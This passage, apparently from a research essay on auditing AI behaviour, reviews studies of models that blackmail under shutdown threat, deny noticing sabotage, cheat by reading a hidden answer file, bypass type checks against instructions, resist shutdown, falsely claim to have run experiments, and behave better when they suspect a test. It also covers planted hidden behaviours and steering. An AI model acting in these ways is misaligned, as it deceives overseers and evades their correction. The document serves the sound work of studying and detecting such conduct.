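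A sentence can also have a strong effect when it appears but contribute little overall because the model seldom writes it. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), inserting reasoning that prioritizes protecting a particular subject made models put that subject first more often. Letting models think for longer gave them more opportunities to reason this way, yet several models put that subject first less often.

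### Motives that the reasoning leaves out

Removing a sentence about survival from the model's written reasoning doesn't remove a motive to survive. The threat of shutdown is still in the prompt, and it can affect which plans the model considers even if the model never writes that it wants to keep running.

Another experiment by Macar and colleagues shows that unstated influences can work this way. They gave a small DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B, and selected 40 questions where the hint made a wrong answer more likely. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied its first few sentences into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue, much as activation patching copies an activation from one run to another.

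The model gave the hinted answer more often as more sentences were copied from the hinted reasoning. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices, including whether to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in the hinted reasoning. Deleting any one sentence would therefore reveal little of the hint's influence.

Singh and colleagues directly compared removing a fact with removing the sentences about it. DeepSeek R1 took a math test and found a note in which "a previous instance" of the model explained that it had made the questions too easy, so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. Asked afterward whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 answered no in 46.9% of runs.

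| Change | Deception rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Remove sentences about the previous instance from R1's reasoning | 33.0% |
| Attribute the tampering to a whistleblowing developer | 7.4% |

The fact in the prompt mattered far more than the sentences about it. Some of the gap may exist because the developer version also changes other things, such as whether the tampering seems authorized. Singh and colleagues tested whether R1 simply trusted a note from itself more. R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions, 12.2% and 16.6%. They conclude that R1's motive was consistency with its earlier self, although they admit it isn't clear exactly what that consistency involves.

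Macar and colleagues' blackmail result is therefore good evidence about the written statements and weaker evidence about the motive. To test the motive, an auditor should also vary the threat itself, for example by having the executive cancel the shutdown.

### What would this run have done?

All these results are rates. An auditor investigating one incident may want to know whether that run would have gone differently. That is harder to answer because the software chooses each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so even rerunning the original prompt may lead to a different action.

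Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026), argues for a simple answer: run the model on the changed prompt, and whatever it produces is something it might have done. In symbols,

P*(y* | y, x, x*) = P(y* | x*)

where x and y are the actual prompt and output, x* is the changed prompt and y* is a possible output under it. The actual output drops out of the right-hand side, so knowing what happened gives no information about what would have happened with a different prompt.

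The alternative is to hold the sampling noise fixed by reusing the random numbers from the original run. The reporting rates under the two prompts then aren't enough to determine whether the changed prompt would have altered that run's outcome. Suppose a ten-sided die supplies the randomness. Under the actual prompt, the model reports a problem on rolls of 1 to 3, a rate of 30%. Under the changed prompt, it reports the problem on five of the ten rolls, a rate of 50%. If those five are 1 to 5, a run that reported the problem would certainly have done so under the changed prompt too. If they are 4 to 8, it certainly would not have.

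An analyst with access to the software could settle the matter by rerunning it with the same random numbers, but Beckers objects that the answer would then depend on irrelevant details. It could depend on the day someone ran the software, if the random seed comes from the clock. Other researchers use a sampling method that favors counterfactual outputs close to the actual one. Beckers accepts that this is useful for some purposes, such as using fewer samples to compare models, but considers it unsuitable for explaining an output, which requires finding small changes to the prompt that lead to a clearly different output.

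The choice changes the answer for Kimi K2.5's emails. For a single run in which the model blew the whistle, the question is how likely it is that the model would not have done so without the ethical content.

| Method | Chance that this run would not have blown the whistle |
|---|---|
| Run again on the changed prompt | 65% |
| Same noise, if removing the content never causes whistleblowing | 46% |
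| Same noise, with no further assumption | anywhere from 46% to 100% |

The first figure is the share of runs on the changed prompt without whistleblowing. The 46% is the 30-point drop divided by the original 65%. Beckers's approach seems better for auditors, since the random numbers have nothing to do with the model's motives. But the 65% describes what the model tends to do and can't establish that the ethical content was the reason in this run.

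The auditor must also decide how much of the run to keep. Singh and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to find a secret number in 15 guesses, each answered by a program that was wrong 30% of the time. The model could cheat by reading the file that contained the number, and it did so in 6 of 99 runs. The researchers then kept only the first paragraph of reasoning from one cheating run, in which the model went over the rules of the task, and had the model continue from there 29 times. It cheated in 25 of them. The chance that the model would cheat was therefore about 6% when it started from the beginning and 86% when it continued from that paragraph.

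### When a model doesn't cover its tracks

*Model Incrimination* also examines whether a model knew it was disobeying. Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic type check to a software library and commit the change, but the library's many existing type errors blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model found a workaround that violated its instructions instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing them would be a lot of work.

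Experiments tested explanations of the model's workarounds by checking their predictions. If the model was avoiding effort, it should use workarounds less often when there are fewer errors, and the rate did fall smoothly as the number of errors fell. If it mistakenly thought that it shouldn't fix the errors, it should sometimes say so when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did. These results make a good case that the model was saving effort.

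The model might have used a workaround instead of fixing the errors because of misalignment or by mistake. To look for concealment, the researchers let the model choose the scope of a review of its work, where only a broad review would catch the workaround. The model did not choose the narrow review more often after using a workaround than after fixing the errors.

Finding no cover-up is stronger evidence in the model's favor if a knowingly disobedient model would usually have hidden what it did. Suppose an auditor starts with a 50% probability that the model knew it was disobeying, and assumes that a model that didn't know would never show a cover-up. If the test would expose a knowing model 95% of the time, finding no cover-up lowers that probability to about 5%. If the test would expose it only 30% of the time, the probability falls only to about 41%.

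Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth for Kimi K2 Thinking. The model might have knowingly disobeyed but been unwilling to deceive, or it might not have understood that the narrow review would protect it. As a positive control, the auditor could instruct a copy of the model to conceal its workaround and check whether it then chooses the narrow review. If it doesn't, the test is poor at detecting an intent to deceive.

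### Tests that the model recognizes

The model might also have behaved well in the review because it suspected a test. Singh and colleagues distinguish noticing that a situation is artificial from working out what the test measures. Only a model that has worked out what is being measured can easily adjust its behavior to get a good result. In their funding-email experiments, Kimi K2.5 wrote in fewer than 10% of runs that it might be in a test, and it blew the whistle about as often in those runs as in the others. This is reassuring, but the comparison misses any suspicion the model didn't write down. Anthropic researchers chose their main case studies from runs in which the model mentioned no evaluation, and they acknowledge that this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

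A model's suspicion about the scenario can also make its behavior look worse. In a third of the runs where Gemini 2.5 Pro had no advance notice of shutdown and failed to comply, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The share was 89% among the failures that followed an explicit warning, though there were fewer of these. Some of this apparent resistance may have been an attempt to solve what the model took to be a puzzle.

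An auditor can also vary the signs that a scenario is a test, by making it look more real or more artificial and comparing how often the behavior occurs. These edits need checking too, because an edit may be too subtle to change what the model does, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5's transcript.

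## Can tools that look inside the model tell an auditor why it acted?

If a model treats a prompt as a possible test but doesn't write this in its reasoning, an auditor has no sentence to remove, and may not find a prompt edit that stops the model from treating it as a test without changing anything else. Some auditors therefore examine the model's activations. They can read an activation to learn what it represents, or change it to learn how it affects the model's behavior.

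An accurate reading of a model's internals can still reveal nothing about what caused its output. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, for example, the hidden value h₁ predicts the output perfectly, but overwriting it does not change the output.

### Tools that read activations

Three tools translate activations into something people can understand:

- A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into a few active features from a large learned set. Each feature has a short label, which another model usually writes after seeing texts that activate the feature.
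- An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them, such as whether the model thinks it is in a test.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in free text. Its training rewards descriptions from which a second network can rebuild the original activation.

AI companies already use tools that look inside the model in system cards, the safety assessments they publish with new models. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, none of which changes what the model computes.

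### What a reading can support

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about a model's internals by Pearl's causal ladder. Its main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does this activation predict whether the model refuses? | An observer can decode refusal from this layer |
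| Intervention | Does changing the activation change how often the model refuses? | Changes here affect refusal on the tested prompts |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | That change would have caused refusal in this run |

Let h be the activation and y the model's refusal. On the first rung, an analyst checks whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). On the second, the analyst compares p(y) with p(y | do(h := h̃)), where "do" means setting h to h̃. Evidence from a lower rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. For example, an activation might predict refusal only because an earlier layer represents something that affects both.

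Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the exact quantity each claim concerns (the estimand) and the interventions it covers. "This model has a refusal direction" specifies neither. An analyst could instead write that adding a certain vector at layer 20 raises the refusal rate on 200 listed prompts from 10% to 60%. That result would not show whether the vector represents only refusal. Their pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the method had shown. Joshi and colleagues attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its findings.

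They also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without additional controls. That seems too pessimistic for claims about the activations themselves, which an analyst can test by overwriting h and rerunning the model with the same prompt and random numbers. The auditor's version of the claim is harder to verify, because nobody can be sure that the overwritten numbers represented only "this is a test".

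### Testing explanations at scale

A reading might still be useful if it helped someone predict the result of an intervention. In *Would this change your answer?*, Adam Karvonen and colleagues tested this on thousands of behaviors that nobody had planted. Their CHIVE pipeline finds and investigates the behaviors in four steps.

1. Sample. The target model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
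2. Screen. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognizing the behavior, which stays the same from then on.
3. Investigate. An agent edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new responses to each version and compares the rates.
4. Verify. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep only investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

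In one investigation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to explain a script. The script contained the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With the values 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9.

| Edit to the prompt | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None | 26 of 30 (87%) |
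| Rename max and min to a and b | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Rename only max | 17% |
| Rename only min | 7% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |

The names misled the model mostly when both were present, since renaming either one removed most of the errors. The last row rules out the rest of the script as the cause.

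Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results as ground truth, because the investigating agent's written explanation may be partly wrong. They turn these results into claims that a particular edit changes the rate of a behavior by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the rate moved by at least 50 points and false if it moved by at most 15. They drop results in between, so sampling noise rarely changes a label. The false claims are still plausible, because each comes from an edit the agent thought worth trying.

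### No tool beat the transcript

The researchers then gave a transcript and a claim to another model, the predictor, and asked it for the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors had only the transcript, while others could also call one of the three reading tools up to five times. The table shows the chance that a predictor rated a random true claim above a random false one, across 1,294 claims about Gemma, where guessing would give 0.5.

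| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, for a target that reasoned in writing before it answered, and with more tool calls. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool and found no improvement.

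The predictors sometimes used what the tools showed. When a user asked for a small model to build a chatbot with, Gemma recommended one that can't generate text. A predictor estimated the probability that Gemma would change its answer if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign of the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so the predictor rightly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

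In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, which led the predictor that used them to wrongly predict that changing the default would make no difference. The predictor with only the transcript was correct because it identified that the name appeared nowhere else.

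The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but not the link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated that the feature caused the behavior for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker hints of a link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved it by just 0.001, since nearly everything useful in them was already visible in the transcript.

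These tools may add little when used to suggest explanations for people to test, though supporters often argue that this is their main value. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested an explanation. They described only the behavior to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published explanation was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The tools may still be useful for finding odd behavior in large collections of transcripts.

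A model also had no advantage in predicting its own behavior. Training on CHIVE's results made Qwen3-8B much better at predicting how edits would change its behavior, but Llama 3.1 8B predicted Qwen's behavior just as well after training on the same data.

### How far the negative result reaches

Karvonen and colleagues excluded ablation, patching and all other tools that intervene, because editing the prompt would have run the experiment the predictor was supposed to forecast, and changing the activations would have come close. Their result is therefore not evidence against those methods. The result also covers only tools that read activations, and the researchers suggest the missing link may be recoverable from the model's weights or circuits.

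Anyone who can edit the prompt doesn't need a tool to predict the outcome, so the test stands in for cases where no clean edit exists. Those cases may differ from the ones tested. Most of CHIVE's behaviors were simple, such as coding mistakes, while system cards cover actions such as writing code to fool a grader, which a model may represent more distinctly. System cards also tend to make claims about what the model believed, for example that it "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy".

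But Karvonen and colleagues point out that this claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions otherwise, and that condition is a claim about dependence. They conclude that causal claims based on reading tools are only suggestive evidence until the tools do better on questions with checkable answers. I agree, and the conclusion is more persuasive because it comes from researchers at the company that relies on the tools.

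### Auditing games

The same kinds of tools have done better in auditing games, where investigators look for a trait that other researchers have hidden in a model. In an early game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four human teams found a hidden objective that involved exploiting the model's reward system. People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so later versions use AI investigators.

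*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such test. The researchers planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and cheating on impossible programming tasks. They trained each behavior in two ways, on documents describing it or on conversations demonstrating it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The combinations gave 56 models. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behavior, and it succeeded if one was right.

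| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue many raw texts | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools all worked from outside the model. Tools that read or changed activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, these tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

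Individual cases were more encouraging. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features about AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 attempts with an activation oracle, but in 15 with the helper that writes the model's first words and has no access to activations.

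Good evidence didn't always lead the agent to the right answer, either. For the model that cheated on programming tasks, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

### Why a planted trait is easier to find

A planted trait often causes unusual activations. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model trained to keep a secret word. An investigator can read which concepts are active just as the model starts to answer and pick out one that isn't in the prompt.

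That strategy doesn't work for Gemma's mistake about the random numbers. The words "max" and "min" are in the prompt, so we should expect to find them in the activations, along with hundreds of other things the model represents. The auditor needs to know which of these caused the mistake. In Dretske's terms, auditors in the games look for a structuring cause, a disposition left by training, but explaining an act also requires finding what triggered it.

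Correctly identifying the trait doesn't establish why the model gave a particular answer. For example, a model trained to flatter may praise an essay because the essay is good. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that a behavior planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerged in ordinary training.

### Readings in a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a real assessment that used such readings. A Claude-based investigator applied a natural-language autoencoder to transcripts that monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of the model, and looked for differences between what the model represented and what it wrote.

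In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, though it had no way to run code. At those words, the descriptions included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". The transcript alone shows that the report was false. The descriptions add some evidence that the model represented it as false, which bears on whether this was a mistake or a lie.

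In another case, the model spent many simulated months talking with a user who had become dependent on it, and kept directing the user toward friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned a grader, but the descriptions called the conversation "a reward-model scoring example". This reading is more informative because the idea wasn't in the prompt, but it doesn't show whether the model would have treated the user worse without that idea. To find out, an auditor would have to suppress the idea and rerun the conversation.

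### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

Researchers have run this kind of experiment on awareness of being tested. They give the model pairs of contrasting texts, for example one describing an evaluation and one describing real use, and subtract one set of activations from the other to get a steering vector v. During a new run, they replace the activation h with

h + αv

where the sign of α determines whether the change strengthens or suppresses the idea, and its size determines by how much. They then measure the behavior again.

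Tim Hua reports that when Anthropic reduced how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test, misaligned responses sometimes became more common. Suppressing awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6 modestly increased some misaligned behavior, mainly going along with misuse and harmful system prompts, according to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, lists the same two increases, with little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. In Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic saw a modest effect on deception and omissions, slightly larger than in earlier models.

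Unlike the readings, these experiments measure a difference in behavior. They suggest that these models behave somewhat better when they represent a situation as a test, so ordinary evaluations may make them look a little safer than they are. Anthropic also offers a less worrying interpretation of the Opus 4.6 result. Checking whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, and it might do the same check on a suspicious request in real use.

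*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) applied the same idea to open models. Suppressing test awareness made some of them safer and others more harmful.

A small effect is also hard to interpret. The steering may not have removed the model's awareness of being tested. Mowshowitz notes that in Opus 4.6, steering reduced what the model wrote about tests more than what it represented without writing. Or the harm and the suspected test may each have been enough to make the model refuse, so that removing the suspicion alone would not change its behavior.

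### Does the vector change only one thing?

The UK AI Security Institute repeated the steering approach on GLM-5, an open Chinese model, in Anthropic's blackmail scenario. The team also tried vectors unrelated to testing, as Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*. One came from two sentences about placing a book on the top or the bottom shelf. The model usually resorted to blackmail when steered toward the bottom shelf, but when steered toward the top shelf it never did and often wrote that it was in a test. These effects were about as large as those of the test-awareness vector.

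The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably detect a real effect, but wants more evidence. An auditor could compare the test-awareness vector with many unrelated vectors of the same strength, and count its effect as evidence about awareness only if it clearly exceeds most of theirs. A single unrelated vector is a poor baseline because, as the book vector shows, an unrelated vector can have a large effect.

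Steering can also create the signs an auditor is looking for. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models steered toward honesty often confessed to misalignment they did not have, so the investigating agent followed false leads.

Researchers can check the method on a model whose behavior in deployment is already known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write Python code with type hints (notes about what kind of data each variable holds) during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering the model to suppress its test awareness made it act during an evaluation as it would in deployment, so steering can reveal behavior that tests would otherwise miss. However, the researchers had deliberately trained the model to link awareness with behavior, and a link that emerged in ordinary training may be harder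 to isolate with one vector.
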